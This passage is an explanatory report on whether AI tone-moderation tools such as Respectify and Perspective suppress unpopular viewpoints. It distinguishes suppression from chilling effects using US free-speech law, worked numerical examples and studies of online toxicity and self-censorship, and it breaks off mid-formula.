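# AI Moderators That Judge Tone and the Suppression of Unpopular Viewpoints

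## What does an AI moderator of tone do, and what would count as suppressing a viewpoint?

Comment moderation means deciding which reader comments a website publishes and keeps. People once did nearly all of it by hand, with some help from lists of forbidden words. Many sites now leave part of it to software that runs a tone check, which judges whether a comment is rude, hostile or negative. Some products add a fallacy check, which looks for a named error of reasoning, such as a personal attack in place of an argument. Both checks can run before any other reader sees the comment.

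AI tone moderators are meant to keep discussions civil without a large staff of human moderators. But they could filter out more comments from one side of an argument, even if no rule mentions that side. People may express an unpopular opinion in angrier words than a popular one, or the opinion may sound harsher to the people whose ratings trained the software.

### The path of one comment

A reader of a newspaper article about a town's plan to close its high street to cars might comment, "Only a fool would close the high street. The shops will be dead in a year." The newspaper in this example uses Respectify, a commercial service that David Millington and Nick Hodges launched on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Site owners can add it to WordPress, the publishing software, or call it from their own programs.

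When the reader submits a comment, the text goes to the service before it can appear on the page. The owner has already registered the article, so the software can compare the comment with it. Respectify's documentation for programmers lists four groups of checks. The first covers logical fallacies, objectionable phrases, negative tone and low effort, and produces a quality score out of 5 and a toxicity score. In this field, a toxicity score is usually a number from 0 to 1, meant to estimate how likely readers are to find a comment rude or disrespectful. Another group tests whether the comment is relevant and whether it touches a topic the owner has banned. The other two check for spam and for dogwhistles, which are phrases that sound innocent to most people but carry a coded message for a few.

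Two of these checks might flag the high-street comment, one for the insult "only a fool" and the other for the negative prediction "dead in a year." The reader could drop the insult without losing anything, but the prediction is their whole point.

The system acts on a comment only when its score exceeds a threshold that someone has set. A low threshold catches more rudeness but also produces more false positives, which are flags on comments that break no rule. One possible action is a rewrite prompt, a message that asks the commenter to reconsider or rephrase before posting. According to Respectify's description of its WordPress plugin, the commenter sees feedback and can edit the comment. The site owner can configure the checks on a settings page.

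How strictly Respectify controls publication depends on its configuration, and the product seems to be moving towards stricter control. On PeerPush's *Respectify* (2026), a product listing from May, a visitor asked whether the service hides flagged comments, queues them for review or only marks them. The maker replied that a coming feature would automatically keep comments unpublished unless Respectify judged them okay, and that the owner could tune what "okay" meant. Authors can ignore advice, but under this feature they would have to satisfy the software to be published.

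Older systems left the final decision to a person. The Coral Project's *toxic avenging* describes how Coral, a comment platform for newsrooms, used a toxicity score in 2017. If a comment scored as toxic, Coral warned the commenter and let them revise it. If the new version still scored as toxic, Coral held it for a human moderator. Moderators also saw a score on every comment, which helped them choose a threshold for their own site. Other sites hide a comment behind a click, rank it lower or remove it after publication. Lower ranking is the hardest of these for a commenter to notice, because a comment ranked at the bottom of the page looks much like one that nobody liked.

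The last stage is appeal, where there is one. *LLMs for online discussion moderation*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong for much the same design as Respectify's, would let authors argue with the model or override it by spending points earned on the site. They could also bet money that a human moderator would take their side. Under an alternative in the same proposal, the site would publish everything with ratings attached and let each reader choose what to filter out. An appeal is of little use to someone who cannot find out what happened. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, recall that their organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, asked for automated moderation to be highly transparent in 2020, when platforms were rapidly adopting it.

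A comment can be blocked for reasons unrelated to what it says. The plugin's change log lists a fix for a bug that could block comments when a site owner had turned on scoring or dogwhistle checks without the relevance check. A commenter affected by this bug could easily have thought the comment was blocked for its opinion. A blocked comment is therefore weak evidence of suppression until someone knows why it was blocked.

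Respectify is useful here because anyone can inspect its design, but it is much less useful as a source of results. PluginsDB's *Alternatives to Respectify* showed 313 downloads of its WordPress plugin and no active installations in May 2026.

### A score learned from ratings, or a rule in plain words

Two technologies can judge tone. The older is the trained classifier. People label a large sample of comments, and a model learns which patterns of words go with which label, then scores each new text. The best-known example is Perspective, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has offered free since 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and the *New York Times* and Vox Media built it into their comment systems, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of the tool and of 241 papers that use or study it.

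Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make others leave the conversation. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions for raters did not require both conditions, so a rater could apply the label for either one alone. People leave discussions over opinions as well as insults, so a rater who followed the instructions could have marked a polite comment as toxic because its position would put others off. How often raters did so is unknown, since Jigsaw did not document who they were or how they worked.

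The premise that toxic content drives people away is doubtful. The same review cites an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, so such content evidently keeps some people there longer.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a collection in which half the texts were toxic, and a score matches neither the share of raters who agreed nor the severity of the comment. The score is easy to misread because such numbers are usually interpreted as the share of readers who would find a post toxic. Social Media Lab's *Communalytic Introduces Civility Analyzer Module* gives this interpretation, in which a post that scores 0.7 would strike about seven readers in ten as toxic.

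Suppose that a score of 0.7 really did mean a 70% probability that a comment was toxic in that even mixture, or odds of 7 to 3. On a site where one comment in twenty is toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the same evidence gives odds of 7 to 57, or a probability of about 11%. Nearly nine in ten comments with that score would be false positives, even though the site's owner believed that 0.7 meant broad agreement among readers.

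Perspective also scored each text without the article, the earlier replies or the speaker's identity, and it used only the first 501 characters. Jigsaw retrained it without announcing every change. When Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored a standard set of prompts in 2023, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. A site's moderation rule could therefore have changed even if its threshold stayed the same. Researchers have also documented errors that affect some dialects and identities more than others.

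Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31 as its last day, with no direct help for sites that need to move. Jigsaw says AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, users who had noticed the closure discussed replacing Perspective with general-purpose language models.

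A large language model doesn't need a set of rated comments for the specific task. Someone writes the rule in ordinary sentences ("criticise ideas, do not insult people"), and the model applies it to the comment, using the article and earlier replies as context if the site supplies them. It can also generate an explanation for the author. In the LessWrong proposal, the host describes the site's values in a prompt, and a rejected author receives a generated explanation of what was wrong and perhaps a suggested rewording. Respectify is partly similar, since an owner can give it a list of sensitive topics and sample dogwhistles.

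Models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are more flexible because they take their policy as a prompt, but Hartmann and colleagues observe that this lets whoever writes the prompt choose the definition, and that prompts get no more careful version control than the older models did. A slant can enter a classifier through thousands of anonymous ratings, whereas it can enter a language model through one sentence on a settings page or through what the model learned in training about which opinions sound unreasonable.

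### The charge of censorship and the makers' answer

In the opinion column *The algorithm that hates for our own good*, Dana Mahr (2025) of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology complains that a machine which once flagged slurs "now evaluates tone, emotion, even intent", and foresees a world in which "dissent can be categorized as toxicity". Mahr also objects to the lack of accountability, since users who appeal get a friendly automated apology and nobody in particular has made the decision. The column offers no measurements, but it suggests using machine learning to map how moderation differs between groups.

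The makers answer partly by pointing to their intentions. Respectify says on its plugin page that its feedback is there to teach good communication and is "not meant for censorship", and that it hopes commenters will need the feedback less over time. Its documentation for programmers promises civil discussion "without censorship", but a few lines away it mentions what users learn "when a comment is rejected". The LessWrong proposal concedes that its design is in effect a censorship mechanism, and defends it on the ground that it covers a single site, which people are free to leave. That defence is fair for a blog but weaker for a town's only local newspaper.

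Little Collie's *Introducing Shepherd* offers a different assurance. Shepherd removes abuse aimed at video makers and other creators, and the company promises that no setting will remove mere disagreement. Its invented example of a protected comment is a blunt complaint about a creator's weakest video in a year. The promise at least concerns what the product does rather than what its makers want, but keeping it still depends on the software telling disagreement from abuse.

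When critics accused Civil Comments, an earlier comment system for news sites, of sanitising dissent, its representative Bogdanoff told Nieman Lab that only about 2% of comments had been rejected, and that a wider group of people speaks up once the personal attacks are gone. The 2% figure doesn't settle whether the system suppressed dissent, because it doesn't show whose comments were rejected. The second claim is plausible but would need its own evidence.

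### Topic, viewpoint, tone and a test for suppression

Three comments on the high-street plan might read "Closing the street would hurt the shops", "Closing the street would help the shops" and "Only a fool would close the street". The first and third both oppose the plan but differ in tone. The first two match in tone but express opposite viewpoints, so a moderator of tone should treat them alike. A matched-pair test involves giving software pairs like the first two and comparing its verdicts.

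In this report, suppression means blocking, hiding or altering submitted comments in a way that falls more heavily on one legitimate viewpoint, whether or not anyone intends it. A viewpoint is legitimate if the site's stated rules allow it, even if few people hold it and whether or not it is true or wise. A gardening forum that openly bans all talk of elections is not suppressing a viewpoint, because the ban covers a topic and applies to every side. A site does suppress a viewpoint if it publicly welcomes all opinions on immigration but moderates comments with a private list of dogwhistles that contains only one camp's phrases.

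"More heavily" means at a higher rate, where the rate for each viewpoint is the number of comments the system stopped divided by the number people submitted. Suppose the newspaper receives 1,000 comments, 900 for the closure and 100 against, and the software rejects 20 of them, the same 2% as at Civil Comments. If ten of the rejected comments come from each side, supporters lose 1.1% of their comments and opponents lose 10%, about nine times the rate. A visitor to the page would hardly notice, because opponents would still write 9.2% of the published comments, compared with 10% of those submitted. If the software rejected only two or three comments in all, a gap between the rates could easily be due to chance.

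Now suppose that all twenty comments contained insults that the rules forbid, perhaps because the opponents include shopkeepers who fear for their living and write more harshly. The gap remains even though there are no false positives, so the definition counts this as suppression. That does not make the removals wrong, since a site may decide to remove insults whoever writes them and accept the uneven effect. But a vendor cannot prove that its software is even-handed by proving that it is accurate. Software that wrongly flagged a tenth of the comments on each side would be a bad moderator, but it would suppress neither viewpoint.

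Alteration is harder to count than removal. If a rewrite prompt leads the angry reader to replace "dead in a year" with "may face some challenges", the comment is published and logged as a success, but much of the prediction is gone. The count should also include drafts that people abandon after such a prompt, since they were submitted, although they leave no public trace. It does not include comments that people never submit because they expect a scolding, a chilling effect that no log of rejected comments records.

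## How does suppression by a moderator differ from a chilling effect?

An opponent of the high-street plan can be missing from the newspaper's comment page because the software stopped their comment or because they never sent one, and other readers cannot tell which. The second case is a chilling effect if the comment would have been permitted and the person kept quiet for fear of the consequences. The term comes from American constitutional law, where scholars still disagree about how the effect works and judges disagree about how to prove it.

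### The legal idea and two explanations of it

In *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney traces the term to a 1951 article by Paul Freund. The US Supreme Court made the idea prominent over the next two decades, when it struck down several overly broad anti-communist laws. A classic statement comes from a libel case, *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Alabama's law required critics of officials to guarantee the truth of every factual claim. Justice William Brennan reasoned that people would then hold back even true criticism, because they might be unable to prove it in court or afford to try.

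Frederick Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978) turned this reasoning into a general theory. All law deters, and nobody minds if it deters crime. Schauer's concern was the lawful speech it also deters because courts make mistakes. Someone who is sure that their words are legal must still allow for the chance that a judge will decide otherwise and for the cost of a defence, and a vague law increases both.

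The theory assumes that speakers weigh costs and benefits. Suppose a blogger would pay $500 to see an article published. Publishing it carries a 2% chance of a lawsuit, which would cost $20,000 to defend, and a 10% chance that the court in such a case would wrongly award $100,000 in damages. The expected cost of publishing is 0.02 × ($20,000 + 0.1 × $100,000), or $600, so the blogger stays silent. If courts never erred, the expected cost would be $400 and the blogger would publish.

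Freedom Forum's *Chilling Effect* reports that Justice Elena Kagan listed similar worries in a 2023 case about threats: speakers may misjudge where the line is, the legal system may misjudge it, and either way there are legal bills. Commenters face smaller versions of these problems. They may not know what counts as negative tone, the software may get it wrong, and an appeal takes time. The stakes are small, but so is the benefit of posting one comment about a high street.

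Penney objects that people don't behave like the blogger. Many experiments show that they seldom make such calculations, and they often don't know what the law is. One review of research on deterrence found its effects "modest to negligible". This objection is strong against a theory about ordinary citizens but weaker against one about publishers with lawyers, since much of the research is about whether punishment deters crime. Comment sections may also suit Schauer's theory better than courts do. A regular commenter gets a decision within seconds, perhaps several times a week, and can learn the odds of rejection from experience, while hardly anyone learns the odds of a libel suit that way.

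In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2025) attributes chilling to conformity. When people are unsure what is allowed, they look for what others seem to expect and do that. Fear of a penalty can contribute, but the main result is speech that fits the perceived norm, and silence is only one form of it. Chen (2026), in *Book review*, illustrates the theory with a bus stop where passengers queue, although no law requires it, because anyone who pushes in may be scolded. Penney lists four conditions that produce chilling: observation, uncertainty, personalisation and power. Threats aimed at a particular person chill the most. Penney also thinks people may conform to abuse where it is the norm, so a chilling effect can make a discussion nastier.

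Chen's only complaint, a mild one, is that the book dwells on American cases. The theory's breadth is a bigger problem. If queueing for a bus is a chilling effect, then so is most politeness, and calling a tone check chilling is no longer much of a criticism. Penney offers a way to separate good chilling from bad, but users of a comment page are likely to disagree about which is which. The theory is also hard to test because it can accommodate silence, milder speech or harsher speech, depending on which norm people perceive. A researcher therefore has to measure the perceived norm before predicting anything.

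The narrower idea of silence out of fear is more practical for counting lost comments, while Penney's account is more useful for comments that appear in softened form.

### Who acts, and what would put it right

A moderator suppresses a viewpoint by acting on comments that people have submitted. In a chilling effect, people censor themselves, and the moderator influences them only indirectly. Youn (2013) defines the legal version as government action that indirectly deters a speaker from exercising First Amendment rights. A private newspaper's comment filter normally falls outside that definition, so any chilling effect it has harms the discussion but is seldom a matter for the courts.

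Unlike a chilling effect, suppression by a moderator doesn't require fear. A commenter whose post disappears may be unconcerned or may not have noticed. Suppression can also leave evidence, because the site can keep the text, the score and the decision. People who disagree about whether the software was fair can then check those records.

An unsent comment leaves nothing to examine, and American courts have handled this difficulty in different ways. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), opponents of Army surveillance argued that it discouraged lawful protest, but the Supreme Court held that a "subjective 'chill'" was not enough to bring a case. It gave the same answer in 2013 to lawyers and journalists who feared that the government was intercepting their calls. Yet between those rulings it let a politician sue over the official label "political propaganda" on films he wanted to show, because he could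 show likely harm to his reputation and his chances of re-election. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, the majority struck down a rule requiring charities to disclose their donors, while Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that nobody had shown a real burden on the donors. *Chill*, a 2026 article in the *Texas Law Review*, finds no consistent test in these decisions.

The privacy scholar Daniel Solove has pointed out that if courts take people's word that they were chilled, anyone can claim it, but people often cannot prove what they would otherwise have said. The same problem arises when a commenter says that a site's tone check has silenced people like them. The claim could easily be true, but the site cannot check it against its records.

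The remedies differ too. A site can repair a wrongful block by publishing the comment, and an appeal may be enough to get it published. Appeals do little about chilling. In *Dombrowski v. Pfister* (1965), Louisiana's side could point out that anyone convicted under an unconstitutional law could appeal. *Chilling effect*, from the Free Speech Center at MTSU, reports Brennan's answer that an appeal might protect the defendants but not other people, whom the law could deter from speaking in the meantime. For a similar reason, American courts sometimes let a person challenge an overbroad law even if it could properly punish that person's own speech. The challenge protects people who have stayed silent and will never bring a case. A newspaper that wants to reach its silent readers has to clarify or change the rule in public, because an email restoring one commenter's post reaches only that commenter.

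In collateral censorship, a related legal idea, an intermediary blocks other people's speech because it fears the consequences for itself. A newspaper worried about a libel suit might block every comment that accuses a councillor of corruption, including the accurate ones. The commenters were willing to take the risk, but the newspaper gains little from any single comment and could lose a good deal. If the policy mainly blocks the council's critics, it is suppression, even if nobody at the newspaper dislikes their opinion.

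A heckler's veto occurs when the authorities silence a speaker because of how a hostile audience reacts or might react. The law professor Harry Kalven coined the term in 1965, and in everyday use it also covers hecklers who drown the speaker out. Online, a group could get a similar result by flagging comments it dislikes until the site removes them. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity carries a milder form of the same risk because it depends partly on whether a comment would drive others away.

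### When the author gives way after a warning

Some comments fall between the two categories. Suppose the reader who called the closure's supporters fools receives a warning about tone and deletes the whole comment. The reader makes the final decision, as in a chilling effect, but does so after submitting the comment and because of the moderator's warning.

A comment withdrawn after the moderator's warning therefore counts as lost to moderation, whatever the reader's motive. It is also a chilling effect if the reader withdrew it for fear of a ban, but the reader may instead have agreed with the warning or lost interest. A log could record the withdrawal but not the reason, which only the reader knows.

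Softening is even harder to classify. Helen Norton argues in the abstract of *Fear and Free Speech* (2025), reproduced on LexBlog, that speakers who fear government punishment often express themselves less or differently. An author who swaps a blunt prediction for a vague one fits the second description. If the author could have ignored the prompt to rewrite and posted the original, the milder wording is at least partly their own decision. Experiments with rewrite prompts can test how much of the original view survives.

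### Counting the losses on each side

Suppose the newspaper's readers have 2,000 would-be comments about the plan over a year, meaning comments they would have posted without moderation. Half dissent from the town's majority view and half support it. The numbers below are invented, and the percentages are shares of the comments submitted.

| | Dissenting | Mainstream | Can the site's log show it? |
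|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be comments | 1,000 | 1,000 | No |
| Never submitted | 100 | 50 | No |
| Submitted | 900 | 950 | Yes, if it keeps every draft |
| Blocked | 90 (10%) | 38 (4%) | Yes, if it keeps rejected comments |
| Withdrawn after a warning | 45 (5%) | 19 (2%) | Only if it keeps drafts |
| Altered | 90 (10%) | 38 (4%) | Only if it keeps the first version |
| Published as written | 675 (75%) | 855 (90%) | Yes, if it can rule out earlier versions |

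After submission, dissenters lose 225 of their 900 comments (25%), while mainstream commenters lose 95 of 950 (10%). Someone who had a complete log and labeled the viewpoints would therefore find dissenters losing comments at two and a half times the mainstream rate. If unsent comments are included, dissenters lose 32.5% of the comments they would have made and mainstream commenters lose 14.5%.

The mainstream side ends up with 180 more comments published as written. Of that gap, 130 arises after submission and 50 before it, so a good log would record almost three quarters of the difference in this example. The split on real sites could be anything.

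Many logs will be less complete than that. Suppose the newspaper keeps only rejected comments and the final versions of published ones. Its records would omit the 64 withdrawn comments, and the 128 altered ones would look the same as other published comments. The newspaper would still find that the moderator blocked 10.5% of dissenting comments against 4.1% of mainstream ones, but it would miss most of the other losses. A visitor would see 765 dissenting comments and 893 mainstream ones, so dissenters would still have written 46% of the comments on the page.

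Even a complete log would be the same whether dissenters had wanted to post only 900 comments or had wanted to post 1,500 and withheld 600.

Even if somebody could find the 100 missing dissenting comments, not all would be cases of chilling. Some readers can't be bothered to argue using a form. Others may keep quiet because they believe they are outnumbered, which researchers call the spiral of silence. If those readers would have been silent without any moderation, their comments don't belong in the table.

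The table also leaves out comments that exist because of moderation. Norton points out that people who fear physical harm from a speaker often speak less too. A shopkeeper who expects threats may comment only if the site removes them. If dissenters lost 325 comments to moderation but people like the shopkeeper added 400 dissenting ones, the page would carry more dissent than before, though the software could still be treating the two sides unequally. Judging the whole system would require both numbers, and the second is as hard to find in a log as the first.

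### How researchers measure silence

The simplest way to measure a chilling effect is to ask people. A 2013 survey for PEN, the writers' organisation, found that 28% of the American writers questioned had curtailed or avoided some online activities for fear of surveillance. A known weakness of such surveys is that what people say about privacy often doesn't match what they do, and they tend to exaggerate their concern.

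The alternative is to look for a change in behaviour after people learn of a threat. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about online surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA). The economists Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches for sensitive terms then fell by about 5%. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016), an article that shares its main title with Penney's later book, looked for a similar change on Wikipedia.

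He took 48 English articles that matched terrorism keywords on a Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Together they received more than 81 million views from January 2012 through August 2014. He also asked 415 people recruited online to rate the topics, including whether they would avoid them if the government were monitoring them. The average answer to that question was 2.62 out of 5, so the topics were only moderately sensitive.

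Average monthly views fell from 2,775,709 before the leaks to 2,249,095 afterwards, a drop of about 19%. That comparison could merely reflect a declining trend, so Penney fitted an interrupted time series, which in simplified notation is

views = b₀ + b₁ × month + b₂ × after + b₃ × months since June 2013 + error.

Here b₀ is the starting level and b₁ is the trend before the leaks. The variable "after" changes from 0 to 1 in June 2013, so b₂ estimates the immediate jump or fall, and b₃ estimates any change in the trend. The model first showed an immediate fall of 995,085 views, more than 30%. But views had spiked enormously in two months because fighting in Gaza sent readers to the article on Hamas. Without that article, the immediate fall was just under 25%, and a rise of about 41,000 views a month became a decline of about 26,000 a month.

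Traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole also dropped by about 15% that June, which leaves roughly 10 percentage points to explain. Penney therefore compared the 30 most sensitive usable articles with other groups. The sensitive articles fell by 26%. Articles on domestic security agencies fell by 19% in one version of the analysis, but that drop was not statistically significant. Correcting for the similarity between one month's traffic and the next changed these figures to 25% and 7%. Articles about infrastructure fell by only 2%, which is a persuasive contrast with the sensitive articles, but the contrast with the security agency articles depends a good deal on the statistical model.

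*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, praised the study's careful method but noted that it counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones. This matters more for the long decline than for the sudden fall, since people change devices gradually. The comparison groups help account for the shift, because readers of other articles, such as those about bridges, were also moving to phones.

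Another doubt is that the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism shortly before the leaks and made an ordinary June look like a slump. The Hamas spikes show how strongly the news can affect this traffic. Penney still stands by his finding of both a short-term and a long-term drop, according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects in the Digital Age* (2026). The evidence is fairly good for the sudden drop but weaker for a lasting one. Schauer thought the behavioural assumptions behind chilling were "most likely unprovable", but the study at least shows that researchers can test some of them.

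Penney's study provides much less evidence about comment moderation, because it examined reading rather than writing and the feared observer was a government. His 2022 article lists earlier studies, including one by Sauvik Das and Adam Kramer (2013) that found extensive self-censorship on Facebook and two, from 2019 and 2020, that link automated copyright enforcement to chilling effects. The copyright studies are closer to AI moderation because software does the enforcing, but they predate moderation by today's language models. A copyright notice also carries a legal threat, whereas the worst consequence of a remark about tone is usually a rejected comment.

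A site could get closer to an answer by recording what people type before they submit a comment. This would capture drafts that people abandoned without receiving a warning, but not comments that they never started. The site would also have to tell readers that it records their typing, which might discourage some of them from commenting.

### Visible blocking and silent hiding

A rejection message that gives "negative tone" as its reason meets all four of Penney's conditions for chilling. It shows the commenter that something has examined their words, addresses them personally, comes from a site with the power to refuse publication, and leaves them unsure what they may say next time. The site can reduce the uncertainty by naming the phrase and the rule it broke, but any personal rejection still meets the other three conditions.

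Later chilling can make a moderator look fairer. Suppose that 60 of the 90 blocked dissenting comments came from people who each wrote one and decide not to bother next year. Everything else stays the same. The newspaper now receives 840 dissenting comments and blocks 30 of them, or 3.6%, slightly less than the 4% it blocks on the mainstream side. An editor watching the block rates would conclude that the problem had gone away. Yet the newspaper still publishes 675 dissenting comments as written, the same number as before, and the 60 missing comments no longer appear in the log because nobody submits them.

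Silent hiding can suppress comments without a chilling effect. The site shows the comment to its author as usual, but to nobody else. If the newspaper had hidden all 90 comments this way, other readers would have lost just as much, but the authors would have had no reason for fear and would probably have kept writing. The log would also have been more informative, because hidden comments would have kept arriving.

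Hiding comments avoids a chilling effect only while the practice is secret. The NSA's programmes were running before June 2013, but the fall in traffic that Penney attributes to them came when the public found out. If the newspaper's readers learned that it secretly hides comments, anyone whose comment had received no replies would have reason to wonder whether it had been hidden, even if it had been visible all along.

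## Can an accurate judge of tone still silence one side more than the other?

Accurate software can still remove a larger share of one side's comments if that side writes more harshly, as the shopkeepers who fear for their living do in the example. To see how large the effect can be, suppose the newspaper has a perfect judge of tone. It flags every heated comment about the high street and no calm ones, so it would pass any matched-pair test.

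Let p be the dissenting share of the submitted comments, a the share of dissenting comments that are heated, and b the share of mainstream comments that are heated. After the judge has removed every heated comment, the dissenting share of the page is

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)].

On a page with both sides present, this equals p only when a and b are equal. The judge in this formula makes no mistakes, so better software cannot close the gap. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026) make the same argument about hate speech in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*. They write that even if everyone agreed on what counted as hateful, removing it would distort the discussion unless toxicity were unrelated to content, which they consider highly unlikely.

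The arithmetic is hard to dispute. The importance of the effect depends on the gap between a and b, and the effect could favour dissenters if they are the calmer side.

### Do dissenters write more angrily?

Dissenters may write a larger share of heated replies partly because they have more people to argue with. Suppose that everyone has the same temper, and that 10% of replies to opponents are heated but only 5% of replies to allies. If nine in ten comments on a page take the majority view and people reply at random, dissenters mostly reply to opponents. Heated replies then make up 9.5% of the dissenters' total, almost twice the majority's 5.5%, even though the groups differ only in size.

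People seem to be ruder to opponents. In *F*** You Biden*, Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) examined 2.4 million direct replies to political posts on X during the 2024 US election. They used a language model to label each replier's party and Perspective to score each reply's toxicity. Under Democratic posts, the median score was 0.237 for Republican replies and 0.156 for Democratic ones. Under Republican posts, it was 0.263 for Democratic replies and 0.164 for Republican ones. These effects are small, as a random cross-party reply would score higher than a random same-party reply to the same party's posts a little under 60% of the time.

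Being outnumbered does not explain this pattern, because Republicans, the more toxic group in replies to Democratic posts, also wrote 66% of those replies, while Democrats wrote only 23%. The data support the simpler claim that people on both sides are harsher towards the other side. Singh and colleagues cite an analysis of nine countries by Falkenberg and colleagues (2024) that likewise found more toxicity between camps than within them, with no consistent difference between left and right.

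Some unpopular views are also extreme. *Cross-Partisan Interactions on Twitter* (Çetinkaya, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) found that users with extreme political views, especially on the far right, tended to use more toxic language. Opposition to a high-street traffic scheme is hardly extreme, so this finding has little bearing on that debate, but it matters for a site that discusses immigration.

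Dissenters may also have more at stake, but the effect on their tone depends on which emotion this produces. In *Emotions and Incivility in Vaccine Mandate Discourse*, a study of social media posts from 2022, a one-unit rise in measured anger roughly doubled the odds of an insult. Anxiety had no such effect, and it reduced the odds of an attack on someone's identity by about 30%. A shopkeeper who is furious with the council may therefore write very differently from one who fears bankruptcy. The study doesn't show that opponents of mandates were angrier than supporters.

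The opposite is also possible, because people who know that the audience disagrees may choose their words carefully to persuade it or avoid a pile-on. Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026), in *Silence and Noise*, surveyed 390 social media users and interviewed 20. Those who felt less support from their audience were less likely to express opinions, and people who did speak often adjusted what they said towards the group's norms. These findings are self-reported, and a person can water down an opinion without becoming more polite. Still, they suggest that the dissenting comments a moderator receives don't represent all dissenters. If the cautious ones stay silent, those who comment could be angrier than dissenters in general.

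Rude dissent also earns few likes. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments*, counted likes on uncivil comments after a 2024 presidential debate. On liberal channels, uncivil attacks on Kamala Harris received 81% fewer likes than uncivil comments with no clear target, while attacks on Donald Trump received about as many. On conservative channels, attacks on Harris received 2.7 times as many likes as untargeted uncivil comments, and attacks on Trump received no more. A dissenter who wants likes thus has little reason to be rude. But the comparison includes only uncivil comments, so viewers may have withheld likes because of the opinion rather than the rudeness.

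One finding counts against the idea that dissenters are generally angrier. Lee and Kim found that people who commented on both liberal and conservative channels had an average toxicity score of 0.247. That is about the same as the score for people who commented only on liberal channels (0.252), though higher than the score for those who commented only on conservative ones (0.215). This evidence is not decisive, because the averages combine comments on friendly and hostile channels, and because Lee and Kim collected the comments about a month after people wrote them, when moderators may have already deleted the most toxic ones.

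Dissenters can also differ from the majority in ways that have little to do with anger. Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025), in *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*, studied more than 6,000 Reddit threads in which users judge other people's everyday dilemmas and the site later reveals the majority's verdict. Users who disagreed with the majority were more likely to convey similarity and power in their writing, while those who agreed were more likely to convey trust, support and knowledge. These findings don't show which group was angrier, and everyday dilemmas probably arouse less anger than national politics.

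The studies make it likely that opposition is modestly linked to heated language in partisan arguments, but they don't establish a link for dissent in general. Where people argue may affect toxicity more than whether they are replying to an opponent or an ally. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021), a study of Reddit, found that 29.8% of cross-party replies were toxic in political forums and 24.4% in non-political ones. Even political replies to opponents in the non-political forums were less toxic than replies to allies in the political ones.

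### A page of 10,000 comments

Suppose a larger page has 10,000 comments, 1,000 of them dissenting, and that 15% of the dissenting comments and 5% of the mainstream ones are heated. The perfect judge removes exactly those heated comments.

| | Dissenting | Mainstream | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Heated, so removed | 150 (15%) | 450 (5%) | 600 |
| Remaining | 850 | 8,550 | 9,400 |
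| Share of the page before | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Share of the page after | 9.04% | 90.96% | 100% |

The judge removes dissenting comments at three times the rate of mainstream ones, which places a greater burden on the people who write them. The ratio isn't evidence of bias, since this judge has none. It also doesn't show that the page is missing much dissent. Removal rates of 0.3% and 0.1% would produce the same ratio, and the page would lose three of every thousand dissenting comments.

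A visitor would see the dissenting share of comments fall from 10% to about 9%. For that share to drop to 5%, the judge would have to remove 55% of dissenting comments while removing only 5% of the others. An accurate tone check could empty a page of dissent by itself only if anger were extremely common among dissenters.

But the share doesn't show which dissenting comments the judge removed. If 40 of the 1,000 dissenting comments complain that the plan would leave disabled residents without a bus stop, and all 40 are furious, the judge removes that entire argument, and the dissenting share is 9% either way. Raw counts are more misleading than either figure. The judge removed 450 mainstream comments and only 150 dissenting ones, so a careless editor could report that the moderator was harder on the majority.

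The 15% and 5% removal rates are invented, and they probably overstate the gap that tone alone would cause. If scores followed a bell curve with the same spread on both sides, the differences Singh and colleagues measured on X would amount to about 0.3 standard deviations. A threshold that removed 5% of the calmer group's comments would remove about 9% of the other group's, and the dissenting share of the page would fall only to 9.6%. Rates of 15% and 5% would require a difference in scores twice as large. These figures are only a rough guide because real toxicity scores are far from a bell curve, with most comments near the bottom and a few near the top.

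The same calculation shows why the ratio of removal rates is a poor way to compare sites. A lenient threshold that removed 1% of the calmer group's comments would remove about 2.1% of the other group's, while a strict one that removed 10% would remove about 16%. The strict site would have the lower ratio, 1.6 compared with 2.1, despite removing nearly eight times as many dissenting comments.

### Five million tweets without the toxic ones

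Habibi and colleagues tried to measure how much removing toxic language changes political discussion on Twitter. They collected about 400 million tweets, posted between 2014 and early 2022, from a representative sample of American accounts that earlier researchers had found by trying account numbers at random. They used a classifier to pick out the political tweets, drew five million of them, and scored each for toxicity with Perspective. They then deleted every tweet in this set that scored above a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removed about 3% of the tweets, and a threshold of 0.5 removed about 10%.

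To compare the collections before and after deletion, they used a language model to turn each tweet into a text embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Tweets with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list is a point in a 768-dimensional space, so five million tweets form a cloud of points. If deletion removes some kinds of content more than others, the cloud's centre moves or its shape changes.

The measure of that change is the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero when two distributions overlap completely and grows as they overlap less. For bell-shaped clouds it is

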